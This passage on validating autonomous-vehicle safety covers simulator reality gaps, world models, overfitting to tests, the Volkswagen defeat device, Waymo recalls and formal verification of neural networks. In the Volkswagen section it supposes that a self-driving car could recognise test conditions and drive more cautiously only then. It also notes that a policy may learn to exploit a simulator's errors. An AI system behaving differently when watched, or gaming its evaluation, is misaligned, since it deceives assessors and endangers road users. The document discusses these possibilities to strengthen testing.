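The finished simulation produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, against 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulated traffic is realistic, but the check isn't very independent, because a model adjusted until each type of crash is about as frequent as in reality will also get the total about right. When they describe the calibration and the comparison, they don't mention holding back any crash data for a separate test. The match therefore shows that the calibration worked, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict crashes it wasn't adjusted to reproduce.

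A stronger check would calibrate the model on some towns or years and predict the crashes in others. It could also compare simulated and real values of quantities not used in the calibration. Liu and colleagues report the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with. Crash records of human drivers also can't show how people behave around an automated car. For example, Autoware often braked harder than necessary, and whether that causes a rear-end collision depends on how the driver behind reacts to a car that doesn't brake like a person.

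The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, both in simulation and when it drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on the Mcity track. The Lincoln test involved real tyres and brakes but still covered only decisions and control. Of the systems they tested, only the Tesla had to find other road users with its own sensors. In the earlier formula for combining failure rates, (1 − p)a + pb, the Autoware tests measured a, the failure rate with accurate inputs, and provided no information about p or b.

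Neither weakness changes the conclusion that Autoware was less safe than human drivers. Its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times theirs, so the traffic model would have to exaggerate the danger enormously for Autoware to be as safe as a person, and perception errors would probably have added crashes. The same test would be much less convincing for a car that scored slightly better than human drivers, because a twofold error in the traffic model or a modest number of missed pedestrians could reverse the result.

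### Simulated runs repeated with real vehicles

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured how much a test can miss when it uses true positions. The experiment had a small model car follow a lane around obstacles on an indoor track, and repeated the runs in a simulated copy of the room. It also included two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In one, the real car drove on the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

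| Software and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, harder course, true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | not tested | not tested |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

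The modular software failed half of its real runs and none of its simulated ones. The failures in the real runs disappeared when the researchers gave the software the true positions of the obstacles, so perception had caused them. An assessor who bypassed this car's perception, as the Michigan researchers did with Autoware, would have missed all four failures.

The end-to-end software's results show that an assessor can't assume a simulator will understate failures. On the harder course, the software failed every simulated run and no real ones, while in the unfamiliar room it passed every simulated run and failed every real one. The samples are small and a model car isn't a road vehicle, but mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every case. The simulator also got the car's motion wrong. The real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14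 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres in both directions.

An older study used a full-size car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers simulated a Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo software as it turned right at a junction where a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then selected seven cases and staged them 23 times on a test track with a pedestrian dummy:

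- They ran the two cases that were unsafe in simulation eight times, and five of those runs were unsafe on the track. In one, the car kept inching forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.
- They ran the five cases that were safe in simulation 15 times, and 14 of those runs (93.3%) were safe on the track. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated distance was 5.85 metres.

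Simulation was therefore very useful for finding dangerous cases, because choosing cases at random would mostly have produced safe ones. It was less reliable as proof of safety. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. The near miss also came from a case that was safe in both repeat runs, with distances of 6.36 and 5.73 metres. The simulator produced one result for each case, while the real car, dummy and timing varied from run to run.

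Some measurements carry over better than others. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a real vehicle followed much the same path through a stunt as the simulated one, but its peak rate of rotation was 40 degrees per second, compared with 208 in simulation. Its top speed was 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8. An assessor could have used the simulator to predict the vehicle's path, but not how fast it would rotate.

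Song and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that a simulator can be good enough for planning and control but unsuitable for perception, which depends on shadows, reflections and other effects that are expensive to reproduce. An assessor therefore has to check a simulator for each kind of conclusion it is meant to support. Few researchers do this thoroughly. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 55 compared their results with a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle were all real. Some of those 55 used recordings instead of new drives.

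### Learned world models

Engineers build a conventional simulator from explicit models of roads, sensors and tyres. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings, usually video, that generates what the sensors would pick up next if the vehicle or robot took a given action. Its output can look very realistic without anyone modelling each object by hand.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* why realistic video isn't enough for a safety test. World models for driving learn mostly from human drivers, who rarely steer towards a wall or brake for no reason. If the software under test does something people seldom do, the world model has to predict what happens next from little relevant data, and safety tests are often about those moments. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona,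 and found that the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions.

One proposed scale has five levels of evidence for a world model. At the first level, the model's output looks plausible. At the second, it also responds to the vehicle's actions. At the third, the model also states the conditions in which it is valid and gives no verdict outside them. At the fourth, testers can also tell the model's errors from the vehicle's. At the fifth, someone has measured whether good results in the model correlate with good results in reality.

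Recent work has started to make such measurements, mostly by checking whether a world model ranks several versions of the software correctly:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight control policies for robots. Their simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials, and the whole evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end processor.
- *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranked six versions of a driving system by how often they changed lanes dangerously or braked late, and the order matched tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher simulated score went with fewer real faults.

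With only six versions, the 95% interval for the first of Xiaomi's correlations runs from about −0.24 to −0.99, so the true relationship could be weak. The robot result is much more certain, with a correlation of 0.94 or higher by the same calculation.

A simulator that ranks two versions correctly is enough for a developer choosing between them, but an assessor who needs a failure rate also needs the scores to be accurate. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores rose together across four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause, which is that some world models show a robot grasping an object when it actually failed to. A line fitted to those models' results would assign a success rate of about 9% to a robot that never succeeds. DreamTrue's own model cut the average error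 from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this was measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. An error of seven points may be acceptable for grasping, but it is far too large for measuring a collision rate of 1 in 10,000.

Searching for failures makes simulator errors a bigger problem. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as physically impossible contacts. A falsification program could similarly exploit a simulator's mistakes to find failures, and return many crashes that happen only in the simulator.

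### Correcting a simulator with real trials

One way to remove false alarms is to rerun each failed test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes keeping only the failures that occur consistently in both. This does not prevent false confidence, because both simulators may leave out the sun glare that blinds the real camera.

Matched pairs of real and simulated trials address both problems. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method in which a small number of pairs measure the simulator's bias, and the assessor then corrects a large number of simulated trials. In its simplest form,

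corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 matched pairs of simulated and real trials, it succeeds 47 times in simulation and 42 times in reality, a difference of 10 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 95% gives a corrected success rate of 85%. The method gives a valid confidence interval for real performance and needs 20–25% fewer real trials than testing without a simulator.

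That saving is fairly small because the correction is only as precise as the real trials it is based on. The method helps even less with rare events. If a car collides once in 10,000 crossings, 50 matched crossings will almost certainly contain no real collision, so they can't show whether the simulator produces collisions at the right rate. Matched trials can still check what leads to collisions, such as when the car first detects a pedestrian and how hard it brakes.

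### Overfitting to a published test

Even with a perfect simulator, a good test result can mislead if the developers have fitted the car to the test, which can happen without any cheating. Suppose a published test always uses an adult-sized dummy that crosses from the right at 5 km/h. The developers run it after each software change and keep the changes that improve the score. After 100 rounds the car passes easily, but it may be no better at stopping for a child who runs out from the left.

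Norden and colleagues warn that testing on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. The zero-failure bound, for example, assumes that a car with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would probably fail at least one of 4,603 runs. But if the developers have already seen those runs and repaired every failure, the car will pass all of them whatever its failure rate in other situations.

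The remedy is to test in situations the developers haven't seen. An assessor can draw new ones from the traffic model after the maker has submitted the software, or search each new version for its own weaknesses. Liu and colleagues randomise the other vehicles' starting positions and behaviour on each lap, partly to make the test harder to game. However, the laps all follow one route through Mcity, a well-known test site, so a maker could still tune a car to the roundabouts there.

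### The Volkswagen emissions case

A maker can also program a vehicle to recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars for years. In the official US emissions test, which Volkswagen's cars passed, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published the results in 2014 without knowing why the Volkswagens emitted so much.

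Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's air-quality agency tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its next year's models. The US Environmental Protection Agency then announced that the software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but the software reduced their effect on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

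In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out the details from the engine computers' code. The software recorded how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with stored curves for the official tests. If the distance matched one of the curves over time, the software kept the cleaner settings. Otherwise it treated the car as being on the road. The researchers then automated the search, examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating function in more than 400.

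The laboratory test was a black-box assessment under known conditions, which the software recognised, so its result did not show how the cars performed on the road. The road test was also black-box, but the software didn't recognise it, so it exposed the gap between laboratory and road results without access to the code. It couldn't establish the cause, and for more than a year Volkswagen could blame technical problems. Only the code showed what the software was designed to do.

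A self-driving car could detect that it was being tested from many clues, such as the coordinates of a known track, the low platform under a dummy or the slightly artificial look of simulated images. If it drove more cautiously whenever it detected them, a black-box assessor would see only safe runs. A difference in crash rates between the track and the road might take millions of miles to show. The assessor could find a difference sooner by comparing things that happen every minute, such as the distance the car keeps from the vehicle ahead and how early it brakes for a red light. If these differ markedly between the track and similar public roads, the assessor has reason to ask for the code.

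### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars for safety, has to publish its tests so that makers know what it expects. It reduces overfitting by covering a wide range of situations and physically testing only some of them. For automatic emergency braking, the maker predicts how the car will perform across a grid of speeds and positions. Euro NCAP then tests a sample of the grid itself and scales the car's score by how closely the results match the predictions.

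For example, if a maker predicts a total of 90 points and the car earns only 80% of the predicted points in the sampled tests, its score falls to 72. The maker doesn't know which cells Euro NCAP will choose, so it has little to gain from tuning the car to a few of them.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols cover a wider range of situations and add variations on the standard ones, to check that a car doesn't pass only under ideal conditions. Makers can use simulation for much of this larger set. They also submit simulated crashes with occupants of different sizes, and physical tests check the computer models used. Euro NCAP gets far more results this way than it could afford to produce itself, and it doesn't have to accept all of them unchecked.

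Spot checks can miss false predictions. If a maker gave false predictions for 20 cells in a grid of 200 and Euro NCAP tested ten cells at random, Euro NCAP would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. It would almost certainly notice widespread exaggeration but could easily miss a problem confined to one or two cells. A maker can also tune a car to the entire published grid or to the standard dummies. These tests reward assistance features in cars with human drivers and don't estimate how often a driverless car would crash.

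### Waymo's school bus recall

The last reason a good result may not carry over is that the vehicle has changed. A recent case at Waymo shows how hard it can be to tell whether an update has worked. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

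In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's school bus software update was adequate. The agency has not thereby found that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites the agency's filing and reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March.

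The filing shows that the update didn't eliminate the problem. It doesn't show that the cars got worse or failed to improve, because most incidents can come after an update even if the incident rate falls. If there were 8 incidents in 5 million miles before the update and 12 in 15 million miles after it, the rate would have halved from 1.6 to 0.8 per million miles. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it.

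Waymo's low injury rate did not reveal that its vehicles were illegally passing school buses, because doing so usually injures nobody. The vehicles avoided collisions on nearly every occasion, but they stopped for school buses less reliably.

A car's operating conditions can also change. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) reports that this was the company's fourth recall in 28 months. Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a very good result was little evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway ramps.

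### What survives a software update

Tests of the old software say something about the new version only if the assessor knows how much the two differ. If they behave identically except in a share d of runs, then

failure rate of the new version ≤ failure rate of the old version + d.

Suppose an update changes only the code for responding to school buses, and logs show that this code affects the car's driving on 1 in 5,000 trips. The new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most 1 in 5,000 trips, and the assessor can concentrate the new tests on school buses. But an assessor without access to the code and logs would have to run both versions to find out how often they drive differently, which takes about as many runs as testing the new version from scratch.

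An earlier test result also can't be assumed to hold for a retrained end-to-end network, because training can change its response to every input. Behaviour can change even when the weights don't. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) moved published driving models to real vehicles and varied one input at a time. One model is meant to store information from recent video frames every half second. When it stored every frame instead, its vehicle detection score fell from 0.481 to 0.420, with the same weights and scenes.

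Parts of the assessment remain usable after a system update. The traffic model is as good as it was because it describes other road users. The assessor can also keep the scenarios and the simulator, and can rerun every failure found in earlier versions. The distribution q(x) used for importance sampling needs more care if it came from the old version's failures, because it may rarely produce the situations in which the new version fails.

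Recorded drives can also be reused. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes running changed software on recorded sensor data, but notes that changing the sensors makes full road testing necessary again. Replay is still an offline test and has the limits described earlier.

Running the old and new versions through the same disturbances can reveal a decline in safety with fewer runs. Suppose the old version fails 100 times in a million runs and the new one 120 times. If each had its own random set of runs, chance could easily explain the difference. If both went through the same million, the assessor might find that both failed in 90 runs, only the old version failed in 10, and only the new one failed in 30. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 10 to 30 only about once in 500 comparisons. *From Research to Practice* describes a related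 method, CoCoMagic, which searches for situations in which the new version breaks more rules than the old one. Practitioners at a large carmaker thought it would suit their tests of successive versions. But they also rated reusing safety evidence across updates 3.8 out of 5 as an open problem, and validating simulators 4.2.

### How often retesting is feasible

Norden and colleagues want tests that can keep up with daily software changes, and simulation can come close. The Michigan competency test has 783 cases, each run three times, for a total of 2,349 runs. At an assumed 30 seconds per run, one computer could finish them in about 20 hours. The driving intelligence test took 936 hours, or 39 days, but more computers would reduce that time.

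Physical tests are much slower. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day to run it about 25 times. At that pace, the 2,349 runs would take 94 days, so an assessor can repeat only a small selection on a track after each update.

Detecting a change in safety takes even longer in road driving. Waymo's cars have had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, the company would need to drive roughly 12 million miles with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 95% confidence level. By then the new release would have been involved in about 16 injury crashes, instead of the 8 expected at the old rate.

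## What white-box verification adds and what it costs

Some faults that take a very long time to appear in tests are easy to find by reading the software. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 left powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its AC electrical power, because counters in its generator control units would overflow at the same moment. A tester who treats the aircraft as a black box has to wait 248 days to see the failure. The interval matches a counter that holds up to 2³¹ hundredths of a second, so a programmer who saw that counter in the code could calculate when the failure would occur.

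A successful white-box check covers every case its assumptions allow, including combinations so rare that no test would reach them. When a check fails, the analyst often gets an input that breaks the requirement and can trace it through the software to the cause. Knowing the cause also helps engineers find the same mistake elsewhere. For example, engineers who understood the 787 fault would look for similar counters in the aircraft's other units.

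### Proofs about code and models

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes three methods that engineers commonly use to prove safety properties of automated vehicles: model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can get into. It might confirm from a model of a delivery robot's software that the robot never drives with its hatch open, whatever order people press the buttons in. The difficulty is the number of states. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has at most about a million, which a computer can go through quickly, but one with 100 variables can have about 10³⁰.

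Theorem proving derives a safety property from assumptions by logical steps, which a computer can check. Suppose a car travels at speed v and its brakes always slow it at a rate of at least b. It stops within a distance of v²/(2b), so it can't hit a stationary obstacle that was farther away than that when the car started braking. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5 m/s², the distance is 10 metres. The proof covers every speed and distance, but it doesn't apply to a car on ice, where the brakes can't deliver b.

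Reachability analysis follows a set of states through time. If a car is 29 to 31 metres from a wall and approaches at 9 to 11 metres per second, a tenth of a second later it is 27.9 to 30.1 metres away. The analyst works out which commands the controller could give from anywhere in that range, computes the next range and repeats. If no range includes a distance of zero, no car that starts in the first range hits the wall. The method requires a known controller and a model of how the car moves.

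ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that use the last two methods. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear systems compares six of these tools, including the theorem prover KeYmaera X, on seven problems.

### Bounds on a neural network

Neural networks need their own methods because their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no person chose. The usual approach is to compute limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. Many networks are built from a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network might compute

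y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a), with a and b each between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound y. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so relu(a − b) lies between 0 and 1, as does relu(b − a). Their sum, y, is therefore at most 2. This bound is valid but too loose, since y is the distance between a and b, which is never more than 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that a − b and b − a can't both be positive. It would therefore fail to prove the requirement "y is never above 1.5", although the requirement is true.

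A tighter method keeps track of a and b. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 is never below relu(z). Putting this line in place of each relu gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1,

since a and b cancel. Here the limit is exact. In a larger network, the straight lines usually leave a gap that grows from layer to layer.

Splitting the problem into two cases can close the remaining gap, even with interval arithmetic. If a is at least b, the second relu is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first relu is zero and y is again at most 1.

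Case-splitting is also why the amount of computation grows so fast. Each relu that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Splitting the input ranges instead works well when there are few inputs. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes to check, but doing the same for the 1,024 pixels of a tiny grey image gives 10¹⁰²⁴. The best tools therefore use straight-line bounds first and split only the cases that the bounds can't settle, a strategy called branch and bound.

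### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare such tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven did. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six groups of problems from the 2026 report.

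| Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu), 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16), 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO), 52 × 52-pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
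| Traffic-sign recognition, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools have become much faster, as results on the 45 ACAS Xu networks show. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, which have 300 neurons each, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 winner typically needed about two seconds for the first properties on the list.

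Size alone no longer prevents a network from being verified. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on a network with 138 million parameters, although Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large to verify. The property being checked matters at least as much as size. Some of those 18 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while the tool failed to settle 77 problems on much smaller vision transformers, whose layers involve more complicated arithmetic.

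The traffic-sign result shows a weakness in the networks more than in the tools, and a buyer would not have learned of it from an ordinary accuracy score. Two of the three networks recognised over 95% of German signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that altered the answer in 36 of 45 problems. No tool proved any of the networks stable around any test image.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One classifier trained to tolerate changes of about 3% in each pixel's brightness labelled only 57% of ordinary small photographs correctly, and a tool could prove its answer stable under such changes for just 35%. Across six classifiers of this kind, 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

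A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding causes subtler problems. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties while two other tools reported counterexamples to 17. That makes 51 verdicts for 50 problems, so at least one property was both proved and refuted. No tool lost points for this, probably because the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limit by no more than 0.0001. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

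Verifiers are getting easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second, settling 3,108 problems.

### Networks that control a vehicle

Most of the competition's problems concern a single answer from a network, so they have the same weakness as offline tests. Even if all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfied every listed property, two aircraft could still collide, because each property concerns a single piece of advice.

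To verify the whole loop, an analyst combines the network with a model of the vehicle and computes reachable sets step by step. Overestimates compound from one step to the next. If each step made the set 10% too large, the set would be about 117 times too large after 50 steps and would probably include a collision that can't happen.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to the network and the vehicle's motion together. Their tool solved 10 of 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. It verified an adaptive cruise controller over 50 time steps in half a second. For a simple wheeled vehicle, it took 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for an older tool and 13 seconds for a third. Neither it nor the five other tools could verify a quadrotor drone, whose state has 12 dimensions. The proofs also treat time as separate steps,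 so they don't strictly cover what happens between them.

In all of those problems, the controller receives exact positions and speeds. A camera makes verification far harder because the analyst needs a mathematical description of every image it could produce. A second study, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), verified an automatic braking system that takes 32 × 32-pixel camera images of a stationary obstacle as input. A small neural network replaced the camera and generated the images. The researchers divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to determine whether the system was safe for every image the network could generate.

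With grey images, they settled all 10,000 cells, including the 38% that earlier work had left open. The car always stopped in time from 6,536 cells and could hit the obstacle from 3,464. Most of these failures are probably due to the limits of the modelled brakes rather than the software. The brakes can slow the car by at most 7.93 m/s², and by a rough calculation no controller could stop in time from about 3,150 of the cells. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end processor. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues had settled just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours, and they expect the full set to take about 3,600 hours.

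The colour result was for a simplified vision network. Within 10 processor-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with the simplified network but only 10 with the one originally published for this benchmark. But the original network's distance estimates were off by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 for the simplified one. A maker who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate vision network.

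In their 2022 review, Zhao and colleagues rated formal methods better than simulation and road tests on the cost of checking a change, because often only a small part of the proof needs revision. That is plausible for a hand-written braking rule, but retraining a network changes its weights throughout, so the verification tool has to compute all the bounds again. Repeating the 1,043 hours of computation would take about ten hours on 100 processors, which a large company could afford for each release. But the resulting proof would cover only one stationary obstacle and an image smaller than most phone icons.

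### A requirement for camera images

The braking proof covers only the images that the substitute camera generates. Nobody has proved that these include the images a real camera would produce, and the researchers trained the substitute on simulated pictures. White-box verification therefore has its own version of the simulator problem, since a proof based on a camera model that omits sun glare doesn't cover braking in sun glare.

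The requirement is also hard to state when a network's inputs are camera pixels. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, which describe where another aircraft is and how both are moving. An engineer can write "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network must not advise a sharp turn" as a range for each input and a condition on the output. But no range of pixel values means "there is a pedestrian ahead", because people look different in different clothes, light and weather, and the same pixel can be part of a coat in one image and a wall in the next.

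Researchers usually substitute a requirement they can state: if the network gives the right answer for a certain image, it must give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. This is useful against small disturbances and tampering, but it covers only images close to those that somebody has already labelled. A network can also meet the requirement even if it performs badly. For example, a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would never change its answer, and a tool could easily prove that.

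Writing requirements for the complete driving software is no easier. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) point out in *EvoEye* that failures can arise from complicated interactions between modules, and that a property capturing them is hard to specify by hand. The OpenPilot crash in blinding sun is an example. An engineer who had thought to require the planner to allow for very uncertain positions would probably have fixed the planner immediately.

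### Code coverage in aviation

Aviation authorities have relied on access to code for decades, mostly without formal proofs. Their main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the possible effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no practical amount of failure-free testing can show that. Under DO-178C, developers instead provide evidence that they wrote down what the software must do, that every requirement has code and tests, and that every piece of code serves a requirement.

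Structural coverage is part of this evidence. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test has touched means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no business being there. The measure gets stricter with the level:

- At level C, the tests have to execute every statement.
- At level B, every decision also has to come out both true and false.
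- At level A, the tests also have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

Suppose a car's software brakes if an object is close and either the radar or the camera confirms it. A single test in which the car brakes can execute every statement. A second test, with the object far away, makes the decision false. The radar could confirm the object in both tests, so they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the camera. MC/DC requires at least four tests, including one where the car brakes when only the camera confirms the object. For a decision with n conditions, the minimum is usually n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ possible combinations.

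Full coverage doesn't prove that software is correct, since a test can execute a faulty line without triggering the fault. But measuring coverage is a good way to find code that the requirements don't account for, which a black-box assessor can't do. The software in the 2015 diesel scandal contained such code, a function that no legitimate requirement would have explained.

Structural coverage is almost useless for a neural network. A network runs on a short routine that multiplies numbers, adds them and applies relu, and a single photograph will usually execute every line and take both branches of each decision. Coverage would then be 100% after one test, whether or not the network had learned to recognise pedestrians, because what it has learned is in the weights.

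### Toyota's throttle software

The inquiries into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars show what experts can and can't learn from reading a vehicle's code. After many reports of the problem, NHTSA asked NASA in 2010 to examine the electronic throttle control. NASA's engineers spent about ten months on it and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, mainly from a 2005 Camry. They used automatic code analysers and model checking, and also ran tests on hardware.

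NASA's 2011 report describes two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle without leaving a fault code. Either the pedal sensors could develop a particular pair of faults, or the software in the main processor could malfunction without the car's monitoring system detecting it. The engineers found no software defect that would open the throttle by itself, and no evidence that either failure had happened on the road. They also wrote that the lack of proof didn't clear the system, because it was too complex to prove free of errors. NHTSA attributed the known cases to floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong one.

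Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, and his team then had about 18 months to review the code for people suing Toyota. In October 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma trial over the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry, in which a passenger died. Barr said that one software task both set the throttle angle and ran several of the car's fail-safes, that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop it, and that the program meant to detect a stopped task could miss it. Toyota had calculated that the software used at most 41% of the stack, an area of memory, while Barr's team put the figure at 94% before counting functions that call themselves. The stack might therefore overflow and corrupt other data. In tests on a Camry, deliberately stopping the task could leave the throttle open.

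Outside tests would have been very unlikely to reveal these serious weaknesses, because a tester would have had to corrupt the right bit at the right moment without knowing that it existed. But Barr could not show that the task had stopped in the Oklahoma crash, since the software kept no record of such events. The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. It found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

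Code review could therefore establish that a failure was possible, but not that it had caused a particular crash. Two groups of capable experts also reached different conclusions from it. Barr's team had more time, and NASA had depended on Toyota for some of its facts. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's could not. A reviewer with access to code still has to check that what the maker provides matches the product.

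### A verified monitor over an opaque controller

With the Simplex architecture, engineers don't have to verify the most complicated software, because something simpler can override it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers and update old ones on safety-critical machines while they were running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that doesn't need to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. In a car, it might only brake to a halt in its lane. The design suits driving networks because, as Sifakis notes, AI components can't currently guarantee the very low failure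 rates that safety-critical systems need.

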